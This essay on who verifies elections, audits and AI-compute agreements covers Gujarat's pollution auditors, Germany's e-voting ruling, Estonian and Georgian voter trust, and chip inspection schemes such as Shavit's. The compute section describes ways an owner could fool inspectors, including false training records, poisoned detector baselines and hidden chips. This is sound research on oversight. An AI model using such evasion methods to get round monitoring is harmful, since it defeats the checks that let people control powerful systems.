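Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The factories chose and paid their auditors, which is also normal in financial auditing. Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose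 their certification for false reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them all.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half of the plants for a new system, which required each plant to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit. A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

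Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Under the new one, such reports were 80% less likely. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the problem came from the incentives and not from a few dishonest firms.

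Hiring more auditors under the old rules could have made things worse, because a plant that chooses its own auditor only has to find one who will pass it. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of being willing to sign a false report. A plant choosing among 10 auditors has a 65% chance of finding at least one who will, and among 30 the chance is 96%. If someone else assigns the plant an auditor at random, the chance is 10% however many auditors there are.

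The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The new system still required trust in the agency that repeated the readings.

Random assignment would be fairly easy to copy. A court or a parliamentary committee could draw an election's auditors by lot from an approved list and pay them from a separate budget, so the office that runs the election would have no say in who checked it.

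### When the check itself is wrong

Well-paid checkers with different software can still all be wrong if the official check has a flaw. In 2019, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found such a flaw in Swiss Post's internet voting system. The system shuffled the encrypted votes so that nobody could link them to voters, and produced a mathematical proof meant to show that the shuffle had not changed any votes. But whoever generated certain numbers for the proof could keep a secret that allowed them to change votes and still produce a proof that passed the official check, no matter how many verifiers ran it correctly.

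The three researchers found the flaw by studying the system's code. Running the check more often would never have revealed it. Swiss Post now invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Swiss Post's latest test found one high-risk issue but no critical flaws.

An election needs some people to run the check and others to examine whether passing it means the votes are correct. The second job takes much rarer skills, so the people who do it are more likely to come from the same professional circle.

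Computers can check that a security proof follows from its assumptions. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that such proofs depend heavily on how people formulate the theorem, and experts often have to check that formulation. In the Swiss case, a computer could have confirmed a valid proof that the shuffle was safe as long as nobody knew the secret, but someone would still have had to ask whether anybody could know it.

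### Weaknesses that outsiders can't examine

The mathematics beneath a scheme can also turn out to be weaker than people thought. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. The companies support a faster move to these standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

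The statement doesn't name any affected algorithm, describe an attack or specify the resources it requires. It also doesn't mention voting, zero-knowledge proofs or attestation. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

Outsiders can't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect any of the checks that elections, public logs or AI chips depend on. Certificate logs and attestation both use digital signatures, and someone who could forge those signatures could fool every verifier at once, though the statement gives no evidence that anyone can.

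*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have inferred or heard. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from official guidance that the discovery may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that doesn't need a quantum computer. Many digital signatures rely on such curves. Bruce Schneier says a reliable source told him that one of them was broken, but notes that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

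Two companies separately found weaknesses, which is some evidence that the problem is real, although their statement doesn't say whether they found the same ones. The assurances that there is no immediate threat are less independent. The companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the NSA (America's electronic intelligence agency) and two other government offices said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that they had made this assessment in consultation with the companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements that followed on 5 December as a coordinated effort to calm fears. The two companies and three government bodies may all be relying on much the same assessment, so they may not amount to five independent sources.

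NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing results Anthropic had reported. Soghoian thinks NIST means the papers Anthropic had already published, not the secret findings.

The people best placed to contradict the official account may not be free to do so. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret. If they spoke out, they could lose access to information about the most important event their field has seen during their careers. Consulting more experts on the same terms would add little, because they would all have made the same promise.

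The secrecy is reasonable, since publishing an attack could help criminals before companies have upgraded their systems. But one honest checker can protect everyone else only if others can confirm what that checker found. Others could do this with Anthropic's papers, which were published on 30 November and described a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. On 2 December, Otto (2026) linked the NSA's warning to those papers in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, though the companies later said that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to them. By 4 December, outside cryptographers had examined the papers and concluded that the attack posed no threat to cryptography in use, but they could not examine the secret findings.

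## Whether the public should and does accept checks that only experts can run

Most citizens couldn't judge the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found, even if the companies published everything about them, and they can't judge the zero-knowledge proofs behind a verifiable election either. They have to take an expert's word for both. Germany's highest court has held that officials may not require citizens to do this in an election, while surveys in Estonia suggest that most people there don't mind relying on experts.

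### The German judgment of 2009

Germany first used electronic voting machines in the 1999 European election, according to the Federal Returning Officer. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2009) reports that 39 voting districts used them in the 2005 parliamentary election. The machines came from the Dutch company Nedap and stored votes only in electronic memory. Two complainants challenged their use. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that someone with brief training could swap a machine's storage in less than five minutes. The interior ministry replied that paper elections carried similar risks.

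The German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 3 March 2009 that the use of these machines had been unconstitutional. It did not decide whether they met the technical security rules, because its argument didn't depend on that.

1. Members of parliament get their authority from the election, and other office-holders get theirs through parliament. A defect in the election therefore affects the whole state.
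2. An election gives this authority only if people can rule out or correct manipulation and refute unjustified suspicion. It isn't enough that officials have a duty to run it properly. The electorate must be able to convince itself.
3. In a republic, elections are the joint concern of all citizens, so checking them is a task for citizens too. Each citizen must be able to understand and verify the central steps without special technical knowledge.
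4. Under the rule of law, citizens must be able to see what state bodies do, and that includes election officials.
5. Nobody can watch a computer's calculation from outside, and a single fault or manipulation can change votes on many machines at once.
6. Voters must therefore be able to check, without computer skills, that the machine recorded their vote truthfully, and interested citizens must be able to check the count. A message on a screen or a printed total doesn't allow this.
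7. Official testing, secure storage, criminal penalties and published source code can't make up for the loss. Only specialists can evaluate the tests and the code, and they do so long before anyone votes.
8. An exception needs a competing constitutional interest. Postal voting has one, because it helps more people to vote. The court found none for the machines. A machine with a paper record could prevent counting errors just as well, a secret ballot doesn't stop voters from checking their own votes, and German officials usually have a preliminary result within hours anyway.

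The argument depends mostly on the third step. Someone could accept the second step and still hold that the electorate convinces itself through experts. The court rules this out by giving the task of checking to each citizen, so no number of expert checkers is enough. A thousand experts might make undetected fraud almost impossible, but a citizen who can't follow their work would still have to trust them.

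The court requires only that citizens be able to check, so low checking rates don't count against its argument. It also approves of machines that print a paper record for the voter to inspect, and of scanners that read paper ballots, because anyone can recount the paper. College Park's election would probably pass for the same reason, whatever its voters thought of the encryption. A risk-limiting audit is a harder case because, although anyone can watch an official read a ballot, few people could explain why 311 ballots are enough.

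The court did not decide whether other technical methods could meet its test. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* says the ruling effectively disqualifies systems that rely on complex cryptography, which goes further than the judgment. Still, it is hard to see how an online election with no paper could pass.

The 2005 result stood. Nothing suggested that the machines had miscounted, and the court gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in office.

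### Whether citizens can leave the checking to others

Paper elections also depend on a few checkers, because hardly anyone watches the count, and those who do see one polling station and rely on strangers for the rest. Willemson argues in *Bits or Paper* that many weaknesses of internet voting have counterparts in paper voting, and that paper seems safer mainly because of historical experience.

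This weakens the court's contrast between paper and computers but doesn't remove it. The strangers at a paper count need no qualifications, and officials don't choose them or know where they will turn up. A dishonest poll worker can tamper with one ballot box, whereas a flaw in shared software can alter votes across the country. On the other hand, the court's empirical claim that fraud with paper is virtually impossible, or at least difficult and risky, is least convincing where nobody from a rival party comes to watch.

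Another reply is that citizens can choose whom to trust. Most people can't check the safety of a bridge or a vaccine, but they have some idea whom to rely on. *I Know, Therefore, I Trust?* (Romanov, Duenas Cid and Solvak, 2025) draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to explain how people who don't know how a system works may still know enough to decide whose judgment to accept. Political parties often guide them. ElectionGuard's designers rely on the same idea when they suggest that voters pick their own verifiers.

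When verifiers disagree, a citizen who can't follow the mathematics can't tell a proof of fraud from a false alarm, and may side with the verifier their party recommends. Relying on experts to check elections also differs from relying on them to check bridges, because citizens use elections to remove the people in charge, including those who appoint the official experts.

Estonia's Supreme Court has been more permissive. In 2005 it upheld a law that lets online voters replace their votes, after the country's president challenged the law as unfair to people who vote on paper. The case was about equal treatment, not whether voters could understand the system, so the court did not reject the German argument. It has since moved further from that argument by ruling that observers may watch internet voting but have no right to run checks.

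The exception for postal voting may offer a way to reconcile the two approaches. A government could argue that citizens abroad, or blind voters like those who used vVote in Victoria, need online voting to take part at all. The argument is much weaker for people who can easily get to a polling station.

Better explanations might also help, though the evidence is mixed. *Intelligo Ut Confido* describes a study in which voters drew how they thought three voting schemes worked. They focused on casting the vote and did not clearly understand the checks. In studies of a scheme called Selene, people seemed to understand the checks better after seeing a possible threat, such as someone manipulating a vote.

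### A verifiable scheme without cryptography

Alon Gat's *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* proposes a five-step method intended to meet the court's test by removing the difficult mathematics. The method is meant to let voters confirm their own vote and the total even if an attacker secretly controls every phone and computer they use.

1. A transparent lottery machine in the voting booth draws a number, for example one with 12 digits, which stays in view.
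2. The voter chooses a candidate on a touchscreen. The voting machine marks a paper ballot and prints a separate receipt.
3. The receipt lists every candidate with a number next to each. The number from the lottery machine is next to the voter's choice. The other numbers belong to earlier voters who chose those candidates.
4. The voter compares the receipt with the lottery balls, puts the paper ballot in a sealed box and takes the receipt home.
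5. Officials publish every number with its candidate, in lists of about 5,000 votes. Voters look for their own number, work out the list's totals from its serial numbers, and check that the totals of all the lists add up to the national result.

Someone who sees the receipt finds a real vote for every candidate, so they can't tell which vote is the holder's. If enough credible receipts disagree with the published list, officials count the paper ballots by hand. They must also carry out a risk-limiting audit.

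The drawback is weaker protection against pressure on voters. The number appears before the voter chooses, so a bully could order someone to vote for one candidate if it is even and another if it is odd, then inspect the receipt. A vote buyer could pay the first person to send in a number that turns out to belong to a vote for the buyer's candidate. Anyone with access to the system's private data may be able to work out a voter's choice from the receipt. Gat accepts these risks partly because phones and postal ballots already let people prove how they voted. The scheme also needs special equipment in every booth, so it can't help people who vote from home. It still uses some cryptography, because each receipt has a digital signature that officials can use to settle disputes.

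Gat calculates that 1,000 careful people could protect an election with 10 million voters, even if a cheat controlled every device. In the example, candidate A leads by 51% to 49%, and the cheat alters 200,000 of A's votes. Half of these votes belong to people the cheat knows won't check. The other 100,000 come from 5 million voters about whom the cheat knows nothing. Each of the 1,000 careful people then has a 2% chance of finding their vote altered, and there is a 99.5% chance that at least ten of them do.

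However, the cheat needs to switch only 100,001 votes to win. The cheat can switch 100,000 of these safely and risks detection on only one, which the 1,000 checkers have a 0.02% chance of finding. The compulsory audit of the paper would still very probably catch the fraud, but the voters' checks almost certainly would not.

The scheme also relies on voters to compare a long number with the lottery balls. In Ann Arbor, only 6.6% of people who had no prompt reported a wrong name on their ballot. Gat expects a simple check to attract far more people than a cryptographic one but has not tested this. The paper ballot alone might satisfy the German court, since voters can read it and anyone can recount it. The published lists would mainly let people look for errors without waiting for officials to open the boxes.

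### Trust in Estonia's online elections

Estonians have voted online since 2005. Solvak (2019), in *Online Elections*, reports that up to 2019, nearly 70% of people on average trusted internet voting. The people who tried the system already trusted it, and using it did not create this trust. About 10% of eligible voters were extremely sceptical.

In *Does Vote Verification Work*, Solvak (2020) examines whether the phone check is linked to confidence, using about 6,000 interviews from six surveys after elections between 2013 and 2019. The table shows how many online voters were "very confident" that the system had correctly taken votes into account.

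| Online voters | Very confident about their own vote | Very confident about other people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know about the check | 49.6% | 35.0% |
| Knew about the check | 67.8% | 52.5% |
| Knew about it but did not use it | 66.2% | 52.4% |
| Knew about it and used it | 71.4% | 51.6% |

People who knew about the check were much more confident than those who didn't, but those who had also used it were only slightly more confident. After controlling for factors such as age, income, education and computer skills, people who knew about the check were 17 percentage points more likely to be very confident about their own vote. Using it was associated with a difference of 7.6 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference in confidence about other people's votes was 3 points for using the check, which could easily be due to chance.

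Solvak acknowledges that these survey correlations can't prove that the check raises confidence, and people who already trust internet voting may be more likely to learn about its features. The people who check are also unusual. In the 2019 parliamentary election, voters checked 21% of the votes cast from Linux computers but only 5% of those cast from Windows, and 61% of the checkers were men.

Solvak nevertheless concludes that verification works, and suggests raising awareness of it. If awareness does create confidence, publicity would reassure people whether or not anyone ran the check, so a dishonest government could use it as easily as an honest one.

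Voters' trust in internet voting may depend more on their trust in the state than on their trust in technology. *State versus Technology* (Romanov, Duenas Cid and Leets, 2025) used surveys of about 1,000 people after each of the 2021 and 2023 elections to estimate how well each kind of trust predicted trust in internet voting, rated from 0 to 10. Its index of institutional trust combined answers about the government, parliament, president, courts, elections and digital state. Its index of technological trust covered online banking, shopping, tax returns and similar services. The regressions controlled for age, gender, education and computer skills.

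A one-unit rise in institutional trust was associated with a 1.26-point rise in trust in internet voting and 39% higher odds of voting online. Odds 39% higher would mean, for example, that 58% of a group voted online instead of 50%. Technological trust was not significantly associated with either outcome, and its estimated effect on trust in internet voting was −0.002 points.

The choice of questions may explain part of this gap. Asking people whether they trust elections and the digital state comes close to asking whether they trust internet voting, and trust in elections was the strongest single predictor. The technological index covers banking and shopping but not the voting software or the phone check. Romanov, Duenas Cid and Leets report that Abdala and colleagues, who also studied Estonia in 2025, defined technological trust by how well internet voting performs and found that this trust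 was what drove people to vote online. These surveys also can't separate cause from effect, since voting online without trouble may itself build trust.

*I Know, Therefore, I Trust?* used surveys from the same two elections and found little support for the idea that institutions matter because people who don't understand the technology rely on the state instead. Trust in government predicted online voting only among people with a lot of technical knowledge. Trust in internet voting itself mattered at every level of knowledge, and it mattered no more for people who knew little.

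### Experiments with audits

Research on how audits affect public confidence is fairly new. Verified Voting (2026), an American group that promotes secure elections, describes its 2024 study as among the first to focus on audits. The study included eight focus groups and a survey of 800 likely voters.

*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports survey experiments with 2,000 Americans. Participants read descriptions of audits and chose between counties whose audits differed in randomly assigned ways. How officials conducted an audit, including who was in charge, mattered much more to participants than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. People are right not to worry about tiny discrepancies, since hand counts usually produce some. But the result suggests that a badly chosen auditor could undermine trust in an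 audit that found nothing wrong.

*Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* randomly assigned people to see a graphic about a real audit or, for comparison, one about recycling. Every version of the audit graphic raised confidence, but only in elections in the place the audit covered. A good audit in Texas may therefore do little to reassure a Texan who doubts the count in Georgia.

Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, found that people felt less confident when they learned how many ballots a risk-limiting audit would examine. Critics of the audit in Texas reacted similarly.

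All these experiments measure how people respond to information they have just read. Real audit laws have a less obvious effect, perhaps because few voters know about them. *Post-Election Audits and Voter Confidence in Election Results*, a thesis from Emory University, found that audit requirements did not predict confidence well. Voters whose candidate had lost the last election were less confident on average than those whose candidate had won. Persuading losing voters is the most important use of an audit, and average confidence can rise slightly without those voters becoming more confident.

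### Georgia after the hand count

In November 2020 Joe Biden narrowly won Georgia, and officials counted every ballot in the presidential race by hand. The Carter Center (2021), which observes elections around the world, calls this the largest hand count of a race in American history. The political parties had monitors throughout the state, and the center was the only nonpartisan organisation with official permission to assess the process. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 General Election Risk-Limiting Audit*, the hand count confirmed the winner. Officials counted the race three times in total, including the machine counts.

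The Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Confidence in Georgia's 2020-21 Elections* reports that 99% of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans were confident in the statewide count after the election, and 52% of Republicans were "not confident at all". More Republicans were confident that officials would count their own vote as intended, but that share fell from 93% before the election to 71% by January 2021. Each survey covered about 500 people, so the figures for one party are imprecise, but the gap between the parties is far too large to be chance.

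The pattern also appeared outside Georgia. In a national survey, the Center for Election Innovation & Research (2021) found that many of Donald Trump's voters still distrusted the result, although states had carried out more audits than ever before.

The hand count may still have persuaded some people. Confidence might have fallen further without it, especially since Trump was telling his supporters that the election had been stolen. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, seeing fraud claims after the 2018 midterm elections lowered Americans' confidence, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore it.

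Trump won Georgia in 2024, and this time officials audited a sample of the ballots (Georgia Secretary of State, *Georgia Audit Confirms Trump Victory*). *UGA poll shows Democrats lost trust in elections with 2024 losses* (Niesse, 2024) reports that about 92% of voters were confident that officials had counted their ballots as intended, up from 78% after the 2020 election. Confidence rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats.

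Confidence was therefore much higher when the check was much smaller. Who won the election seems to have mattered more than how much was checked, although Georgia had also changed its election law in 2021. McKee (2025) finds that the law, which a Republican legislature passed, appears to have raised Republicans' confidence and lowered Democrats'.

These figures also cast doubt on Joe Oltmann's demand for a full hand count in Texas. Georgia held one, and most Republicans there didn't believe the result. They could reasonably have objected that Georgia had introduced ballot-marking devices statewide that year, and that a hand count can't detect names that a machine printed wrongly.

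Apart from that weakness, the hand count was the kind of check the German court wanted, with people reading names on paper while others watched. It failed to convince most of the losing side, while most Estonians trust a system whose inner workings few of them could check. Public belief evidently doesn't depend on whether ordinary people can follow a check. This doesn't refute the court's argument, which was about whether citizens have good grounds for trust. A suspicious Georgian could at least understand what the counters were doing, whereas a suspicious Estonian would need technical training to understand the checks on Estonia's system.

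### Whose word persuades doubters

Doubters who won't examine the evidence themselves have to hear about it from someone they believe. The losing side's expert is a promising choice, because that expert would be glad to find a fault. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the expert's approval should count for more.

Suppose an ally of the winner would approve a correct count 99% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. An expert for the loser might approve a correct count only 60% of the time, because some would object whatever they found, but would approve a false one just 2% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, an approval multiplies the odds that the count is correct by the chance of approving a correct count divided by the chance of approving a false one. This ratio is about 1.1 for the ally and 30 for the loser's expert. Someone who starts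 out 20% sure that the count is correct should be 22% sure after the ally approves it, but 88% sure after the loser's expert does.

The opposite is true of complaints. With the same numbers, a complaint from the ally divides the odds that the count is correct by 10, while one from the loser's expert divides them by only about 2.5. The loser's expert therefore needs evidence that others can confirm, such as a failed proof in a published election record.

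Georgia's experience is discouraging. Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state whose office confirmed Trump's defeat, was a Republican, and so was Matt Mashburn, a State Election Board member who watched an audit and was pleased with how it went. GBH's *After Attacks on Election Integrity, Georgia Officials Work to Rebuild Confidence* (2021) quotes Mashburn's frustration that officials had better tools than ever for confirming a count, "But the public has the least amount of confidence."

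Both men spoke against their party's interest, but they were not the kind of losing-side experts the calculation requires. They were responsible for the election and had their own reasons to defend it. Trump had also publicly attacked Raffensperger, so many Republicans may no longer have seen him as one of their own. The party monitors at the hand count were closer to the losing side, but sending monitors doesn't commit a party to accepting what they see.

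Some Republican-led counties later ran their own hand counts. Niesse (2023) describes one in Spalding County, where observers from both parties clapped when the hand count of absentee ballots matched the machine count. Local people who had wanted to test the machines could now vouch for them, but Niesse wrote that it was not yet clear whether this would raise confidence.

The experiments by Jaffe and colleagues show that it matters who conducts an audit, and Georgia's experience suggests that belonging to the right party isn't enough. It is much less certain how many doubters would accept the verdict of an expert chosen by their own side. The case for asking opposed parties to check an election rests more on reasoning than on evidence about what voters believe.

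Officials can arrange the check so that such a verdict is harder to dismiss. Each party could name its expert before the election, when nobody knows who will lose and every side has a reason to want a competent checker. The parties could also agree in advance what data the experts will receive and what counts as a failed check. Rival parties are unlikely to depend on the same funder, although two large parties might both ignore a fault that harms a small one. If party leaders reject their own expert's findings, many of their supporters will probably side with the leaders, even though the check is just as sound.

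## How many checks, and by whom, for AI chips

Rival governments could face the same choice about who does the checking if they agree to limit AI. Suppose they agree that nobody may train a model using more than a set amount of computation. Training is the long calculation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips for months, so they are hard to carry out without a large organisation. But a forbidden run needs the same hardware as a permitted one and may differ only in its code and data. Each government would therefore declare its chips and what they do, and inspectors would have to check whether the declaration was true.

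### From a chip's memory to a training record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out one way to do this, modelled partly on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

1. A group of governments keeps a directory of who owns each AI chip, starting from the factories that make them.
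2. At random moments, about once every ten days, built-in software briefly freezes each chip. It copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and records a hash of that copy. The owner can't swap in innocent weights first, because the moment is unpredictable.
3. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and saved versions of the weights, and gives the inspectors hashes of it.
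4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory and visit them, or have the owner send them to a neutral site. They confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The owner has to match each hash to a training record. Inspectors re-run short stretches of that training and see whether they get nearly the same weights. They do this on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
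6. Programs on the same cluster test whether the run broke the rules. The inspectors learn the answer without seeing the owner's data or model.

Inspecting a single chip can expose a run that used thousands, because the weights on that chip depend on everything that happened in the run. An owner who refuses to cooperate also gives inspectors reason for suspicion, as a company does when it refuses a financial audit.

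The fifth step is the least developed. Two honest runs of the same training diverge slightly, so inspectors must accept an approximate match. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the test with false records. Shavit leaves a secure version of the test as an open problem and suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. That would make cheating riskier but also stop outsiders from judging whether the tests were any good.

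The second step also has a gap. Owners also use these chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and the built-in software has no simple way to tell the difference. Until it has one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the scheme could only show that no forbidden run took place on the chips the owner let inspectors monitor.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four questions. Did the chips do the work the owner declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did known data centres do any undeclared work? Does anyone have hidden chips? A cheat will pick whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the lowest of the four detection rates. For example, if inspectors would catch 95% of three kinds of violation but only 30% of those that use hidden chips, a cheat would use hidden chips and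 face a 30% risk of being caught.

They then describe six "layers", each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps signed records of its work | People have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Added devices copy some of the data that passes between chips | The most useful taps need redesigned hardware |
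| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers re-run part of what the owner declared | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence | States spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

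Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, but Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs.

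*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more on simple physical access. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. States willing to let inspectors in could start immediately, whereas most of the other methods need years of research.

The same work also proposes limiting the connections between chips. For instance, the chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers to users, but it would be too slow for thousands of chips to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

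### What researchers had tested by late 2026

The most advanced tests measure a chip's electricity use. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Without any examples of forbidden work, software learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle or running a trained model, and raised an alarm when the pattern changed.

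Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among permitted work. The software caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

The method also fails badly if the owner cheats while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like. In one test, Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold. The software then missed all the training in a run that shared the chip with permitted work, and nothing warned the inspectors. A test run of ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because the software still caught more than 99% of that.

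Kimpson summarises two other 2026 studies in which software learned from examples of permitted and forbidden work. The software identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy. Against one disguise it had not seen before, detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other. In the second study, an extra test restored detection to at least 98%.

These results are encouraging for such a young field, but Kimpson tested one chip and a small model, with an owner who did not adapt to the detector. Other proposals are further behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a plan to let a large training run start only after several parties had cryptographically signed their approval. Nobody had built a prototype, and it was unclear what should happen if one party didn't respond.

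### The sampling rule from nuclear inspections

Whatever method inspectors use to examine a chip, they have to decide how many to examine. Nuclear inspectors have a rule for this. Suppose a store holds N items, d of them are bad, and inspectors will accept a probability β of missing them all. A statistical manual from the IAEA tells them to check

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

items, rounded up. This follows from the formula for voters' receipts. With a checking rate of n/N, all d bad items go unchecked with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ, which the rule sets equal to β.

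In the manual's example, a fuel plant has 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium. Someone who wants to steal 1,500 kilograms has to empty 75 of them. Inspectors need to check 470 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was emptied.

The rule is slightly cautious. Two IAEA statisticians, Krieger and Burr, find in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation saves at most three samples in realistic cases. More seriously, the rule treats all the items in a group as alike. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* that real items differ, and that a thief need not take the same amount from each.

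Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and misuses 1,000 of them (this example comes from neither the IAEA nor Shavit). For a 5% chance of missing all 1,000, the rule gives 299.1 checks. The exact calculation shows that 299 are enough, the same number as for an election in which a cheat has switched 1% of the votes.

The country could spread the misused chips across several sites. The IAEA manual shows that this doesn't help a cheat, as long as inspectors plan their checks of each group of items as if the whole theft might happen there. With ten data centres of 10,000 chips each, inspectors would check 30 chips at each centre. Several companies could also each lend a few chips to a forbidden run, so Shavit suggests that an international inspectorate treat all the world's chips as one pool.

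Shavit's own figures are for a 90% chance of detecting a year-long run within 30 days of its end. The table shows how many checks an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would face each year. The last two rows are projections for larger versions of Chinchilla.

| Size of training run | Calculations needed | H100 chips needed for a year | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 |
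| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 19 | 13,300 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| Chinchilla with 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

The nuclear rule gives a similar answer for the last row. With 4,030 misused chips and a 10% chance of missing them all, it requires 58 checks. Shavit's figure is slightly higher mainly because about one chip in 20 would go 30 days without saving a copy of its weights.

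Shavit promises this level of detection only for runs at least twice as large as the agreed limit, because copies that a chip saved before a run passed the limit can't show that the run went over it.

### Where chips differ from votes

Unlike an election cheat, who has to alter a certain share of the votes, a forbidden training run needs a certain number of chips, however many others exist. Inspectors looking for 1,000 misused chips among 10 million would need about 29,900 checks instead of 299. Better algorithms make detection harder still by reducing the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model.

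Inspecting chips is manageable for large training runs. Shavit assumes a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run the size of a larger version of Chinchilla with 280 billion weights. Inspectors would then need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But 10 million chips may no longer be a cautious assumption, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

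#### Chips that are not on the list

Random sampling can't find a chip that is missing from the directory. If 900 of the 1,000 misused chips were missing, 299 checks would have only a 26% chance of finding at least one of the other 100. If all 1,000 were missing, no number of checks would find any of them.

Shavit would count chips where they are made, since fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable ones in 2023. That would miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that companies had already sold, some of which governments may never locate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) bases its controls on moving chips into monitored facilities, which would leave inspectors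 fewer places to visit.

Technical progress on known data centres doesn't solve the problem of undeclared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to log all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, but it doesn't cover undeclared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how someone might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a large training run on monitored chips.

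#### Short violations

Unlike an altered vote, which stays altered until someone checks it, a misused chip can return to permitted work within hours. In Shavit's scheme, a chip misused for one day has less than a 10% chance of saving a copy of the weights that day. If a country misused 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a day, 299 checks would have about a 25% chance of finding evidence of the misuse.

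Short violations matter less for large runs, because finishing sooner takes more chips. A run that needed 314 chips for a year would need about 115,000 to finish in a day. Shavit calculates that changing the length of a run improves the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Short violations are mainly a problem for rules on smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model for a dangerous purpose, which Shavit's scheme doesn't try to detect.

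#### The owner controls the site

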